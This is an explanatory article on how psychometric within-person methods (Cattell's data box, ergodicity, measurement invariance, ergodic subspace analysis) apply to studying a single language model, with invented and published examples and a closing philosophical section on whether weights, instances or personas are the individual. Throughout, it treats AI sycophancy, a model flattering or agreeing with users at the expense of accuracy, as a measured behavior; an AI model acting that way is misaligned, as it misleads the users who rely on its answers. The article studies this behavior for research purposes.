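# What counts as the individual and the occasion when studying one language model's behavior

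## Persons, variables and occasions, and their candidates in a language model

Researchers now give language models many of the tests that psychologists give to people, including personality questionnaires, choices between gambles and situations that reward flattery, and they look for behaviors that rise and fall together. Psychologists have an established method for studying this in one person, which is to measure the same variables many times, hours or days apart, and compute how they vary together. This kind of analysis is called idiographic because it concerns one individual over many occasions, whereas most psychological research concerns differences between individuals. Applying the method to a language model requires two decisions that psychologists seldom have to think about. The researcher has to decide what counts as the individual, which is the unit whose variation over occasions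 is studied and to which the conclusion applies, and what counts as an occasion, which is one of the repeated measurements of the same variables on that individual.

Suppose a researcher measures sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, and risk-taking, which is preferring a gamble to a sure payment equal to the gamble's average payoff. The two scores correlate at .4, and the researcher writes that sycophancy and risk-taking go together "in the model". This leaves unclear which individual and which occasions the claim is about, because the correlation could come from quite different data. The researcher may have tested forty models from different companies once each, put the same questions to one model five hundred times, reworded the questions five hundred ways, scored every reply in a single long conversation, or tested a series of versions that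 the developer saved while the model was still in training. A correlation of .4 in one of these data sets implies nothing, by itself, about the correlation in the others, which could be zero or negative.

### Cattell's data box

The vocabulary for this question comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell. As Revelle (2009) recounts in *Personality structure and measurement*, Cattell proposed in 1946 that psychologists think of their data as a box whose three dimensions are persons, tests and occasions. Each entry in the box, *x*(*i*, *v*, *t*), is the score of person *i* on variable *v* at occasion *t*. Psychologists had mostly been working with a single slice of this box, and Cattell's arrangement made the other slices visible.

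In R-technique, the familiar slice, the researcher fixes the occasion *t* and correlates *x*(*i*, 1, *t*) with *x*(*i*, 2, *t*) over many people *i*. A positive correlation means that people who score high on one variable tend to score high on the other. In P-technique, the researcher fixes the person *i* and correlates *x*(*i*, 1, *t*) with *x*(*i*, 2, *t*) over the occasions *t*. A positive correlation now means that when this person is higher than usual on one variable, they tend to be higher than usual on the other. With more than two variables, researchers using either technique usually go on to factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the whole table of correlations. The two techniques apply the same arithmetic to almost entirely different numbers, because a slice across people and a slice across occasions share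 only one person's scores on one occasion.

The first P-technique study appeared a year after the data box. Cattell, Cattell and Rhymer (1947), in *P-Technique Demonstrated in Determining Psychophysiological Source Traits in a Normal Individual*, repeatedly measured one healthy person on a set of psychological and physiological variables. They also used some of these variables in a coordinated R-technique study, and a parallel P-technique study followed a clinical patient. They noted that practically every factor analysis published by then had used R-technique. They found a fatigue factor in their single subject and readily identified the other factors with general personality factors from earlier R-technique research.

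The founding study reported that the two slices largely agree. One would expect a fatigue factor to appear over a run of occasions, since everyone is tired on some of them. But the study had only two people, and resemblance between factors is a loose test of agreement. Whether and when the slices must agree is a mathematical question that psychologists did not seriously take up for another half century.

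According to Revelle, Cattell added two dimensions to the box in 1966, one for background or preceding conditions and one for observers. Both have counterparts in research on language models, where the text before a question can greatly change the answer and a second model often does the scoring.

### Why results across people need not hold within one

Typing is the standard illustration of disagreement between slices. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, take it from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Across people, faster typists make fewer mistakes, so speed and number of errors correlate negatively. Within any one typist the correlation is positive, because a person makes more mistakes when typing faster. Both findings are correct, and Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) explain in *Integrating Intra- and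 Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that the pattern across people comes from a third variable, typing ability, since better typists are both faster and more accurate.

The same thing could happen with sycophancy and risk-taking. In an invented example, some companies train their models harder for careful, accurate answers than others do, and those models both flatter less and gamble less. The two behaviors would then correlate positively across models. But within each model, they could correlate negatively as its instructions vary, because an instruction to be cautious might lead the model to defer to the user more and gamble less. A researcher who had only the data across models and wrote that the behaviors go together "in the model" would then have the sign wrong for every model in the sample.

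The condition under which this cannot happen is ergodicity, a concept that psychologists borrowed from the physics of heat. A process is ergodic when one individual's long record and a sample of many individuals give the same statistics. Two requirements stand behind it. Stationarity is constancy over occasions: the mean, the variance and the dependence between measurements a given distance apart all stay as they are. Homogeneity is sameness across individuals of the process that generates the data. (The exact conditions are those for normally distributed processes.)

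Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, illustrate the stationarity and homogeneity requirements with one made-up study each. In the first, a student learning to differentiate functions becomes less frustrated as their skill improves, so the level of frustration drifts and the record is not stationary. In the second, a researcher follows several people with a daily diary and finds that each becomes less anxious after a drink, by the same amount. The researcher then surveys a large sample on one evening and finds that people who drank more are more anxious. The sign reverses, even though a drink has the same effect on everyone, because people differ in their average drinking and average anxiety. Homogeneity therefore requires people to have the same averages as well as the same dynamics.

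Peter Molenaar made this into a general argument against the way psychologists work in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). Molenaar (2015) restates it clearly in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*. He treats each person as a system that generates a series of measurable states over time. Standard methods, from analysis of variance to factor analysis, pool scores over people and treat each person as an interchangeable draw from one population. Under a theorem that the mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931, which holds for measurable processes of any kind, such pooled results carry over to a single system only if the process is constant over time and the same across people. Learning, habituation, development and adaptation all involve growth or decline, so they violate the first condition almost by definition. Results across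 people then have no lawful relation to results within a person, and a psychologist who wants knowledge about individuals has to start from the records of individuals. Molenaar and Campbell (2009) conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that within-person analysis has to replace the standard kind wherever the conditions fail.

This argument removes the guarantee that the two slices match, but it does not show that they disagree in any given case, and "no lawful relation" is stronger than some of Molenaar's colleagues would accept. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, point out that the slices can match in part, or can match once the analysis accounts for the particular ways people differ or change. In their example, a drug trial, experimenters assign patients to drug or placebo at random, which balances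 out the differences between patients. If the experimenters also assume that the effect is stable over time, they can read the result as an effect within the average person. Borsboom and Haslbeck add that medicine learned that smoking causes cancer, a process inside individual bodies, largely by comparing people with one another. Data across individuals can limit which theories about the individual remain plausible, but without further assumptions they cannot supply the number that a within-person study would have found.

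### A demonstration in human data

Fisher and colleagues used six existing data sets to measure how much the slices differ in practice. The largest differences appear in the first data set, which covers 78 people, 43 with an anxiety or depressive disorder and 35 healthy. Four times a day for thirty days, each participant received a text message and rated their feelings and behavior over the preceding hours on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants provided an average of 130 observations each.

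Fisher and colleagues used every score twice. For the within-person results, they computed the correlation between two variables over each participant's own record, which gave 78 correlations, one per person. For the between-person results, they took one observation from each of the 78 people, computed the correlation across those people, and repeated this for 78 such cross-sections. Both analyses use the same people and questions, so a difference between the results cannot come from a difference in samples. The table gives the average correlations, with standard deviations in brackets. Its last two rows come from the sixth data set, a Dutch diary study that contributed 535 individual records and 85 cross-sections of 58 people.

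| Pair of variables | Within persons | Between persons |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | .47 (.23) | .75 (.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | .40 (.22) | .71 (.08) |
| Fear and avoidance of activities | .23 (.23) | .46 (.11) |
| Calm positive and negative feelings | −.46 (.21) | −.66 (.07) |
| Excited positive and negative feelings | −.39 (.22) | −.43 (.08) |

Depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the two main symptoms of depression, are so strongly correlated across people that they look nearly like one thing, but they are only moderately correlated across a typical participant's days. For excited feelings, in the last row, the correlations across people and across days agree on average. Across the nine comparisons in the six data sets, Fisher and colleagues found that the averages agreed in four and disagreed in five.

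The standard deviations may matter more than the averages. In every comparison, they were between 2 and 4 times as large within persons as between persons. Some spread is unavoidable, because a correlation from a limited number of observations is imprecise. But with 130 independent observations and a true correlation of .47, the usual formula, (1 − *r*²)/√(*n* − 1), gives a standard deviation of about .07, and the actual figure is .23. Most of the spread must therefore come from real differences between people in how strongly the two symptoms are correlated, and the average of .47 describes few of them well. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that fear and avoidance were negatively correlated in a small portion of participants, who were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

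Consecutive ratings from one person tend to be similar, since a bad evening is often followed by a bad morning, and this could distort the within-person correlations. Fisher and colleagues removed this carry-over by predicting each rating from the preceding ones and correlating the parts the predictions didn't explain. The average correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure fell from .47 to .41, which widens the gap to the between-person figure of .75. That between-person figure is probably partly due to the sample mixing patients, who score high on most symptoms, with healthy people, who score low on most. Such a sample will show strong correlations across people almost regardless of how the symptoms vary from day to day. The same thing happens in a survey of language models that mixes small and large models, or old and new ones.

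### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. It combines the tokens it has received with a very large collection of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The same weights and input give the same probabilities. Training sets the weights by adjusting them slightly in each of a long series of steps. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different points in training. The public normally uses one late checkpoint, and conversing with it doesn't change its weights.

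The program then picks a token, usually by a random draw. The seed is the number that starts the random draws. Repeating a request with the same seed should give the same text if the computer does the arithmetic identically, and a new seed will usually give a different text. (Training also begins from a random seed, which affects the weights themselves.) A setting called temperature controls how much the draw matters. The program divides the score *s* of each candidate token by the temperature *T* before converting it to a probability, so that the probability is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*). If there are two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one comes up 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. The experimenter therefore partly sets how much a model's answers vary, which has no real parallel in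 a diary study.

A language model calculates each token using only its weights and the context, which is the text it receives as input. The context typically begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever runs the service, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies in order. At each turn the model processes the whole conversation so far, and it keeps no other record of what happened. Products that advertise a memory generally copy stored notes into the context.

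An instance is one model running through one conversation, regardless of the hardware it runs on. A popular model has many instances at any moment, which share the same weights but have no access to each other's conversations. A thread is a conversation carried on by successive instances, possibly of different models, as when a user switches to a newer model halfway through. A persona is a recognizable character with stable dispositions that a model adopts in its output. The polite assistant that most users meet is one persona, and a system prompt that describes a reckless stock trader will produce another from the same weights.

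### Four candidates for each role

A diary study raises few of these decisions. The psychologist doesn't have to decide who the participant is, because the person who answers on the thirtieth day has the same body as the one who answered on the first, and remembers doing so. Dates and times put the occasions in order. If the participant rates mood and worry at nine one evening, both ratings belong to the same occasion, and whatever happened that day could have affected both. The psychologist still has to make some choices, mainly about time. Hamaker and Schuurman note that a process can be roughly stationary over one stretch of time but not over a longer one, or can look stationary until someone measures it more finely.

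With a language model, nothing settles what counts as the individual or the occasion. The same weights can hold ten thousand conversations at once, so the occasions may have no order in time. An experimenter can also copy a conversation at its twentieth turn and continue it in a hundred different ways, all equally valid as continuations of the original. If the experimenter runs a sycophancy test in one conversation and a risk-taking test in another, the two scores share the weights and perhaps some of the wording, but it is unclear in what sense they belong to one occasion. Philosophers disagree about which of these entities, if any, could have a mind. Researchers can choose a unit of analysis without resolving that question, and they have to choose one because they must decide what each row of the data table represents before they can compute a correlation.

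The table lists the main candidates. Its rows do not pair an individual with an occasion.

| Candidate individual | Example | Candidate occasion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One released model, the same in every conversation it has | Random seed | The same two tests, run 500 times with a new sampling seed each time |
| Checkpoint | The copy saved halfway through training, as distinct from the final one | Prompt | The same two tests in 500 different wordings |
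| Instance | One conversation with one user, from greeting to goodbye | Conversation turn | Both behaviors scored in each of 60 successive replies |
| Persona | The reckless trader, wherever a system prompt calls it up | Training step | Both tests given to copies saved after every thousandth step |

A checkpoint is a set of weights, but it has its own row because a researcher who names a checkpoint is separating it from others in the same training run, while one who uses the model's product name may be grouping several together. The choice of individual also limits the choice of occasions. Neither a single checkpoint nor an instance can vary over training steps, so training steps can serve as occasions only if the individual lasts through training, such as the whole run with all its checkpoints.

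A persona can count as either an individual or an occasion. Suppose a researcher writes 200 system prompts, each describing a different character, and tests each character once for sycophancy and once for risk-taking, all on the same weights. If the weights are the individual, the characters are 200 occasions, and the correlation between the two tests is a P-technique result about one model. If each persona is an individual, the same data cover 200 individuals on one occasion, and the correlation is an R-technique result about differences between characters. To learn whether sycophancy and risk-taking go together within one persona, such as the reckless trader, the researcher would have to test that persona repeatedly, with new seeds or new prompts.

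## Statistical theory: how the choice of individual and occasion changes the result

Factor analysis rests on an equation for the scores that one individual gets on one occasion. If we give the individual and the occasion separate subscripts, we can see what two individuals must share before a result about one holds for the other. We can use similar algebra to determine whether random seeds can serve as occasions, a question specific to language models.

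### The factor model

Suppose individual *i* takes several tests on occasion *t*. The factor model for the scores is

*y*ᵢₜ = μᵢ + Λᵢηᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the list of scores, and μᵢ is the list of this individual's long-run averages, one for each test. The factor levels on that occasion, ηᵢₜ, are measured as distances from the individual's usual level. The table Λᵢ contains the loadings. A loading is the number of points a test score rises when a factor rises by one unit. The remainder, *e*ᵢₜ, affects each test separately, so the remainders of two tests are uncorrelated.

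The correlations come from the loadings. Covariance is the average product of two scores' differences from their means, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Suppose a model has a single factor, eagerness to please, with a variance of 1, on which sycophancy loads 0.8 and risk-taking loads 0.5. The two scores then have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 over occasions. If each score has a variance of 1, their correlation is also 0.4.

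The subscripts on μᵢ and Λᵢ allow every individual to have different averages and loadings. They have no *t*, which already assumes that neither changes over occasions. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, start from a version without that assumption. They also add a second equation, in which the factor levels depend on the levels at the preceding occasion:

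ηᵢₜ = αᵢₜ + Bᵢₜηᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + ζᵢₜ

In their version, ηᵢₜ is the factor level itself, not a distance from the usual level. The constant αᵢₜ helps set that level, Bᵢₜ describes how much carries over from one occasion to the next, and ζᵢₜ is what is new on each occasion. Carry-over matters for the turns of a conversation because each reply becomes part of the input to the next.

### Homogeneity and stationarity in symbols

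Σᵢₜ is the table of variances and covariances of individual *i*'s scores at occasion *t*. Stationarity means that, for each individual, the mean of *y*ᵢₜ is the same μᵢ and the table Σᵢₜ is the same Σᵢ at every occasion, and the covariance between scores *k* occasions apart depends only on *k*. Homogeneity means that the averages, loadings, remainder variances and carry-over are the same for every individual, so the subscript *i* is unnecessary. If both conditions hold and the scores are normally distributed, the process is ergodic, and a single mean μ and a single table Σ describe every individual on every occasion. Adolf and colleagues also require the eigenvalues of B to be smaller than 1 in absolute value, which ensures that disturbances die out.

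*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* gives an example of how strong this requirement is. If 20 percent of a population smoke and smoking is ergodic, then everyone smokes for 20 percent of their life.

Nobody can test the full condition in people. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* (von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle, 2020) points out that estimating Σᵢₜ would require several observations of the same person at the same moment. Psychologists therefore have to compare averages, such as each person's covariances over the whole study. With a language model, an experimenter can continue copies of one conversation a thousand times, each with a new seed. The spread of the next replies is the spread for one instance at one point, given the conversation so far. This measurement is easy to make, but whether the thousand continuations still belong to one individual is a separate question.

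### Why different averages are enough to break ergodicity

Epskamp (2020), in *Psychometric network models from time-series and panel data*, shows how the two kinds of covariance fit together. If the process is stationary, then

covariance across individuals = covariance of the individuals' averages + average covariance within individuals

If individuals differ only in their averages, μᵢ, and share the same loadings, remainder variances and carry-over, then the covariance within individuals is the same for everyone. The covariance across individuals also includes the variances and covariances of the averages, so the two match only if everyone has the same averages.

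In an invented example, sycophancy and risk-taking each have a variance of 1 over occasions within each of forty models, and a covariance of 0.3, so they correlate at .3 within every model. The models' averages also differ, with a variance of 3 on each test and a covariance of −1.5. A researcher who tests every model once will find a variance of 4 on each test and a covariance of 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2, which gives a correlation of −.3. The sign reverses even though behavior varies in the same way within every model. As Epskamp stresses, a researcher with only one round of tests cannot separate the variation within models from the differences between them.

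Companies train language models differently, so the models differ in their averages. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated runs of one model gave much more similar profiles than different models did. Full ergodicity across released models would require them to have the same averages, so it is hardly worth testing for.

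The length of a study affects which differences count as stable. Epskamp gives the example of the relation between living in a city and using cannabis. Over three days nobody moves house, so the relation can only appear as a difference between people. Over three years some people move, and part of the relation can appear within them. He therefore prefers the term "local stationarity", meaning constancy during the period of measurement. Similarly, a system prompt contributes to the model's average in a study that keeps it fixed, and to the variation over occasions in a study that varies it.

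### The weaker question of equal loadings

Two individuals with different averages may still vary along the same dimensions. Psychologists study this using measurement invariance, which requires that who took the test, and when, affect a score only through the factor being measured. Two equally agreeable people should then get the same score on an agreeableness item, apart from random error, even if one is keener to make a good impression.

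Measurement invariance in the factor model requires individuals to have the same loadings, remainder variances and intercepts. An intercept is the score expected when the factor is at a fixed reference level. An individual's average μᵢ combines the intercept with the individual's usual factor level, so two models may differ in average sycophancy because one is more sycophantic, which is consistent with invariance, or because the test is biased against one of them, which violates it. Adolf and colleagues call invariance of this kind measurement equivalence and distinguish it from ergodicity. Individuals who satisfy it can still differ in their usual factor levels, in how much the factors vary, and in how the factors relate to one another.

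Even measurement equivalence is hard to meet. Adolf and colleagues reanalyzed diaries in which 22 students had rated themselves on 30 adjectives for 90 days. They chose three students whose records showed no obvious trends, and twelve adjectives that normally indicate extraversion or agreeableness. For each pair of students, they compared models that set more and more parameters equal, using two standard criteria that reward fit and penalize complexity. Both criteria favored equal loadings for every pair and rejected equal intercepts.

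The support for equal loadings is modest. On one criterion, the version with equal loadings beat the version with separate loadings by only 3 to 7 points, whereas adding equal intercepts worsened the result by 66 to 199. Adolf and colleagues also assumed that all three students had the same two factors, and some agreeableness adjectives, such as "helpful", had loadings near zero. They conclude only that the same dimensions seem to underlie the variation within each of the three students. Equal loadings alone would not support the further claim that these dimensions also account for the differences between the students.

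This is the more useful question for most purposes in language model research. A researcher can ask whether a group of sycophancy tests rises and falls together in the same proportions in two models, even if one is far more sycophantic on average. If these proportions, the factor loadings, differ, a factor named "sycophancy" may refer to different things in the two models. The number of factors may also differ, since Borsboom and Haslbeck count it among the properties that need not carry over between levels.

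Two individuals can have equal factor loadings but different correlations between the factors. *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter* (Borsboom and Dolan, 2007) gives the example that alcohol makes Borsboom more sociable and Dolan less so, although sociability is the same attribute in both. Similarly, sycophancy could be a single well-measured factor in two models but correlate positively with risk-taking in one and negatively in the other. Borsboom and Dolan also note that measurement invariance over time does not imply stationarity. A factor may drift without limit, as in a random walk, while every test continues to measure it equally well. A sycophancy score can therefore be as valid at turn 60 of a conversation as at turn 1, even if the model has become steadily more sycophantic.

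### Finding the dimensions that two levels share

Ergodicity can also hold for some combinations of variables and fail for others. Von Oertzen and colleagues designed ergodic subspace analysis to find out which. The method takes two covariance tables as input, one for differences between individuals and one for variation within them, and has four steps:

1. Average the two tables.
2. Rescale and rotate the variables so that, in the averaged table, every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. A direction is a weighted combination of the variables, such as their sum.
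3. Find the directions in which the two tables differ most. In each direction, a share λ of the variance comes from differences between individuals and the remaining 1 − λ from variation within them.
4. Subtract the within share from the between share. The result runs from 1, for a direction that exists only between individuals, to −1, for one that exists only within them. Values close to zero, for instance between −0.1 and 0.1, mark the shared directions.

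Von Oertzen and colleagues work through the typing example by hand. Speed and accuracy both have a variance of 1, and they correlate at .5 across typists and −.5 within each typist. The average of the two tables has no correlation, so the second step changes nothing. For the sum of speed and accuracy, the between share is .75 and the within share is .25, which gives a value of 0.5. For the difference between speed and accuracy, the shares are reversed and the value is −0.5. Neither direction is shared, because the sum reflects general ability, which varies mostly between typists, while the difference reflects the choice between speed and care, which varies mostly between one typist's pages.

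They also applied the method to about a hundred young adults who each performed nine cognitive tasks in roughly a hundred sessions. With long-term practice effects removed, two directions mainly reflected differences between people, four mainly reflected variation within them, and three reflected both roughly equally. The direction most typical of differences between people, with a value of 0.314, was general ability, on which all nine tasks have positive loadings. The direction most typical of variation within people, with a value of −0.542, contrasted speed on number tasks with speed on verbal tasks. General ability, the best-known factor in the psychology of intelligence, is therefore a comparatively poor guide to how one person's performance varies from day to day.

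The method isn't specific to people, but it has two limits that matter more for language models. First, it compares amounts of variance as well as patterns. If models differ from one another far more than one model differs from run to run, nearly every direction will look like a difference between models. A researcher interested only in the patterns would have to scale the two tables to the same total variance before comparing them. Second, the precision depends mainly on the number of individuals. In simulations by von Oertzen and colleagues, adding individuals reduced the error much more than adding occasions did. This is a problem for language models because few distinct models are available, even though more occasions are easy to collect.

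### Why seeds alone produce no factors

Now take one set of weights as the individual and keep it fixed. The law of total covariance is a standard identity in probability theory, and Epskamp's formula has the same form, with persons in the place of prompts. For two scores *a* and *b* and a prompt *p*, it reads

Cov(*a*, *b*) = Eₚ[Cov(*a*, *b* | *p*)] + Covₚ(E[*a* | *p*], E[*b* | *p*])

Let *a* be a sycophancy score and *b* a risk-taking score. The prompt *p* is everything the two tests share apart from their own questions, such as the system prompt and the style of wording. E means an average, and the subscript *p* means that the average or covariance is taken over prompts. The within-prompt part, Eₚ[Cov(*a*, *b* | *p*)], is the covariance across many repeats of one prompt, averaged over all prompts. The between-prompt part, Covₚ(E[*a* | *p*], E[*b* | *p*]), is the covariance between a prompt's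 average sycophancy and its average risk-taking. The conclusions about language models that follow are derived from this identity and are not published findings.

Suppose the experimenter asks the two questions in separate calls to the model, with no shared conversation and an independent seed for each. With fixed weights, the probability of each sycophancy score depends only on *p* and the sycophancy question, and the draw in one call doesn't affect the draw in the other. The two scores are therefore independent given *p*, so Cov(*a*, *b* | *p*) is zero for every prompt and the whole within-prompt part is zero.

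If the experimenter also uses the same prompt every time, the between-prompt part is zero too, because a single prompt has only one pair of averages. The true correlation is then exactly zero for any model and any pair of behaviors. With 500 runs, the observed correlation will typically be within about .05 of zero by chance. Nothing links run 17 of the sycophancy test to run 17 of the risk-taking test, so the experimenter could shuffle one column without losing any information. A factor analysis of such data would find only noise, even if the model had a very distinctive character.

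Two diary ratings from the same evening share the person's mood and tiredness, but two separate calls to a language model share only its fixed weights and whatever the experimenter puts in both prompts.

All the structure in such data therefore comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose, again as an invented case, that one model has these average scores under four system prompts:

| System prompt | Sycophancy | Risk-taking |
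|---|---|---|
| Cautious assistant | 4 | 2 |
| Blunt adventurer | 2 | 4 |
| Eager salesman | 4 | 4 |
| Strict auditor | 2 | 2 |

If the experimenter uses only the assistant and the adventurer, the averages correlate at −1. With only the salesman and the auditor, they correlate at 1, and with all four the correlation is zero. The averages depend on the model's weights, since another model might respond to the same prompts quite differently, but the experimenter chooses the mix of prompts. A claim that two behaviors go together "in the model" is therefore incomplete without a specified population of prompts, such as the requests that users of a particular service send. A diary study has a milder version of this problem because the psychologist doesn't choose the participant's days.

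Seeds still affect the size of the correlation. Let ρ be the correlation between the prompt averages, and let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the shares of variance in the two scores that come from differences between prompts, with the rest coming from random draws. With one run per prompt, the correlation between the scores is ρ√(*h*₁*h*₂). If ρ is .8 and both shares are one half, this correlation is .4. Averaging ten runs per prompt raises it to about .73. A higher temperature usually adds random variation, which tends to weaken the correlation. Two laboratories using the same weights and prompts can therefore report different correlations because they chose different temperatures or numbers of runs.

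### Shared contexts and reused seeds

The within-prompt part can be nonzero if the model answers both questions in one context, because the input for the second question then includes the first answer. A random draw that made the first answer flattering therefore changes the probabilities for the second.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a questionnaire about how they intended to behave and then a task, either in the same conversation or in separate calls. In the sycophancy task, the model judged a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion, and judged again, and the score was how often it changed its answer. They ran each model under 54 conditions, which combined different temperatures, seeds, system prompts and questionnaire versions, and computed the correlation within each model. For sycophancy, stated intention and behavior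 correlated at .47 on average in the same conversation, but at −.07, indistinguishable from zero, in separate calls with the same temperature, seed and system prompt. For honesty, where the questionnaire measured the model's attitude to calibrated confidence, the correlation fell only from .67 to .53.

The sycophancy result would be expected if the correlation came from the shared context. For the honesty result, Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a correlation that survives separation reflects something the model acquired in training. But a disposition that is the same in every call cannot by itself produce a correlation over calls, because a constant does not covary with anything. Something that varied must have affected both scores. It could be the temperature, the system prompt, the seed or the questionnaire version. The questionnaire version is a candidate because the analysis adjusted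 the sign of the behavioral score according to which of two contrasting policies the questionnaire described. The experiment does not distinguish their effects.

Reused seeds are a separate exception, although the size of their effect in practice is unknown. Suppose the program chooses between two answers by drawing a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and picks the first answer in its list if *u* is below that answer's probability. The flattering answer has a probability of .5 and the gamble a probability of .2. Two calls with the same seed use the same *u*. If flattery and the gamble both come first in their lists, the model flatters when *u* is below .5 and gambles when *u* is below .2, so every gamble coincides with flattery and the correlation is .5. If the gamble comes second in its list, the model gambles only when *u* is above .8, so no gamble coincides with flattery and the correlation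 is −.5. The sign depends on the order of the list, not on risk or flattery. The effect is probably weaker in long replies, which depend on many draws, and using a new seed for every call removes it.

### A model with two characters

The next example is also invented. The weights, prompts and settings never change, but the correlation between sycophancy and risk-taking still takes four different values. At the start of each conversation, the model adopts one of two characters with equal probability and keeps it to the end. One character averages 4 on both sycophancy and risk-taking, and the other averages 2 on both. Within a conversation, each score has a variance of 1 across replies, and the two scores have a covariance of −0.5. Once the character is set, each reply is independent of the others.

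If the instance is the individual, the correlation over replies is −0.5/1 = −.5, whichever character the model has adopted. A reply that flatters more than usual for that conversation tends to be more cautious than usual.

If the weights are the individual, the replies from all conversations are pooled, so differences between the characters also count. The characters' averages lie 1 point above and 1 point below the overall mean of 3 on both tests, which adds 1 to each variance and 1 to the covariance. Each variance becomes 1 + 1 = 2, the covariance becomes −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the correlation is 0.5/2 = .25.

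If the researcher averages the scores within each conversation and correlates the averages, the reply-to-reply variation averages out as conversations get longer, leaving only the differences between characters. The correlation approaches 1 and is about .98 with 60 replies per conversation. If the researcher instead measures sycophancy in one conversation and risk-taking in another, the model adopts a character independently each time, so the correlation is zero by the law of total covariance.

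| What the researcher correlates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Replies within one conversation | −.5 |
| Replies pooled from many conversations | .25 |
| Averages of long conversations | 1 |
| Sycophancy in one conversation with risk-taking in another | 0 |

Which correlation to use depends on the question. Someone already in a conversation who wants to know what an unusually flattering reply implies about risk needs the correlation of −.5. Someone who sees a single flattering reply without knowing which conversation it came from needs .25. An auditor looking for conversations that go wrong in both ways needs 1.

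The process is stationary. Before a conversation begins, the expected sycophancy score at any turn is 3, the variance is 2, and the scores of any two replies in that conversation correlate at .5, however far apart the replies are. But the process is not ergodic, because the instances are not homogeneous. The average over one long conversation approaches either 4 or 2, not the expected score of 3. Even a thorough check for trends over turns would not reveal this.

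The loadings, by contrast, are identical in the two characters because the scores vary together in the same way around both sets of averages. The weaker condition therefore holds here, although ergodicity fails. Ergodic subspace analysis finds no shared direction either. The difference between the two scores has a value of −1 because it varies only within conversations, and their sum has a value of 0.6 because it varies mostly between conversations.

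A researcher who can identify the character can correct the mismatch. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* describes this as conditional ergodicity, meaning that the conditions for ergodicity hold once the analysis controls for the factors that distinguish individuals or occasions. Among conversations with the same character, the pooled correlation is −.5, the same as within a single conversation. This is difficult in practice because the researcher has no list of the characters.

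### What each kind of occasion requires

Occasions are exchangeable if every reordering of them is equally probable, so their order is uninformative. Exchangeable occasions are stationary, because a change over time would make some orders more probable than others. They need not be ergodic. For example, the replies within a two-character conversation are exchangeable, but their average still depends on the character. In real conversations, order usually matters because earlier replies influence later ones.

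In the table, the entry on stationarity over training steps combines Molenaar's point about learning and development with Epskamp's idea of local stationarity. The other entries follow from the definitions and derivation above. All four rows assume that the researcher scores the same behaviors in the same way throughout.

| Occasion | Ordered or exchangeable | What stationarity would require | What the variance represents |
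|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Exchangeable, if the seeds are independent | Nothing beyond fixed weights, prompt and settings | The spread of possible answers to one input |
| Prompt | Exchangeable, if the researcher draws prompts at random from a defined set | The same set of prompts throughout the study | The model's response to differences between prompts, plus random draws |
| Conversation turn | Ordered | The same mean, variance and dependence between turns early and late, although the context keeps growing | Change within a conversation, including responses to the user and to earlier replies |
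| Training step | Ordered | A stretch of training that no longer shifts the behaviors | Learning, plus random variation in testing each checkpoint |

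## Philosophical arguments: weights, instances, threads or personas as the individual

The invented model with two characters gave four different correlations, depending on how the researcher grouped its replies. Philosophy might help in choosing a grouping, since several philosophers have recently asked which entity, if any, has the beliefs and desires that a language model seems to express. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem. It includes whether simultaneous conversations belong to one mind or to thousands, and whether a single conversation has the same mind throughout. They add that someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction still has to decide whose beliefs the fiction is about.

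### Models, hardware and threads

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most detailed list of candidates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He asks what a user is talking to, and speaks of quasi-beliefs to avoid assuming that it has a mind. According to a passage quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief, whether or not the system really has it. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has one about the space its apartment occupies.

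Beckmann and Butlin list his five criteria for an interlocutor. It should itself process the messages and produce the replies (interactivity) and last through the conversation (persistence). Its apparent beliefs and desires should fit together (coherence) and be the ones a theorist attributes to it (faithfulness). It should also be a single system (unity).

The obvious candidate for the individual is the model, the architecture together with its weights. Some dispositions recur across conversations, which supports this choice. Congdon mentions the Claude models' support for animal welfare. Chalmers rejects the model as the individual because it is an abstract function that could exist without ever running, it doesn't change as a conversation proceeds, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no one character fits it.

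A copy running on a particular machine is a concrete candidate for the individual, but a service may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and the next in California, while each machine works on many users' conversations in parallel. Beckmann and Butlin report that Derek Shiller, in *How Many Digital Minds Can Dance on the Streaming Multiprocessors of a GPU Cluster?* (2025), therefore finds it more promising to start from the pattern of activity and accept whatever hardware carries it. Anyone who instead picks out a physical system first, and then asks whether it has the right organization for a mind, will find no machine that matches a conversation.

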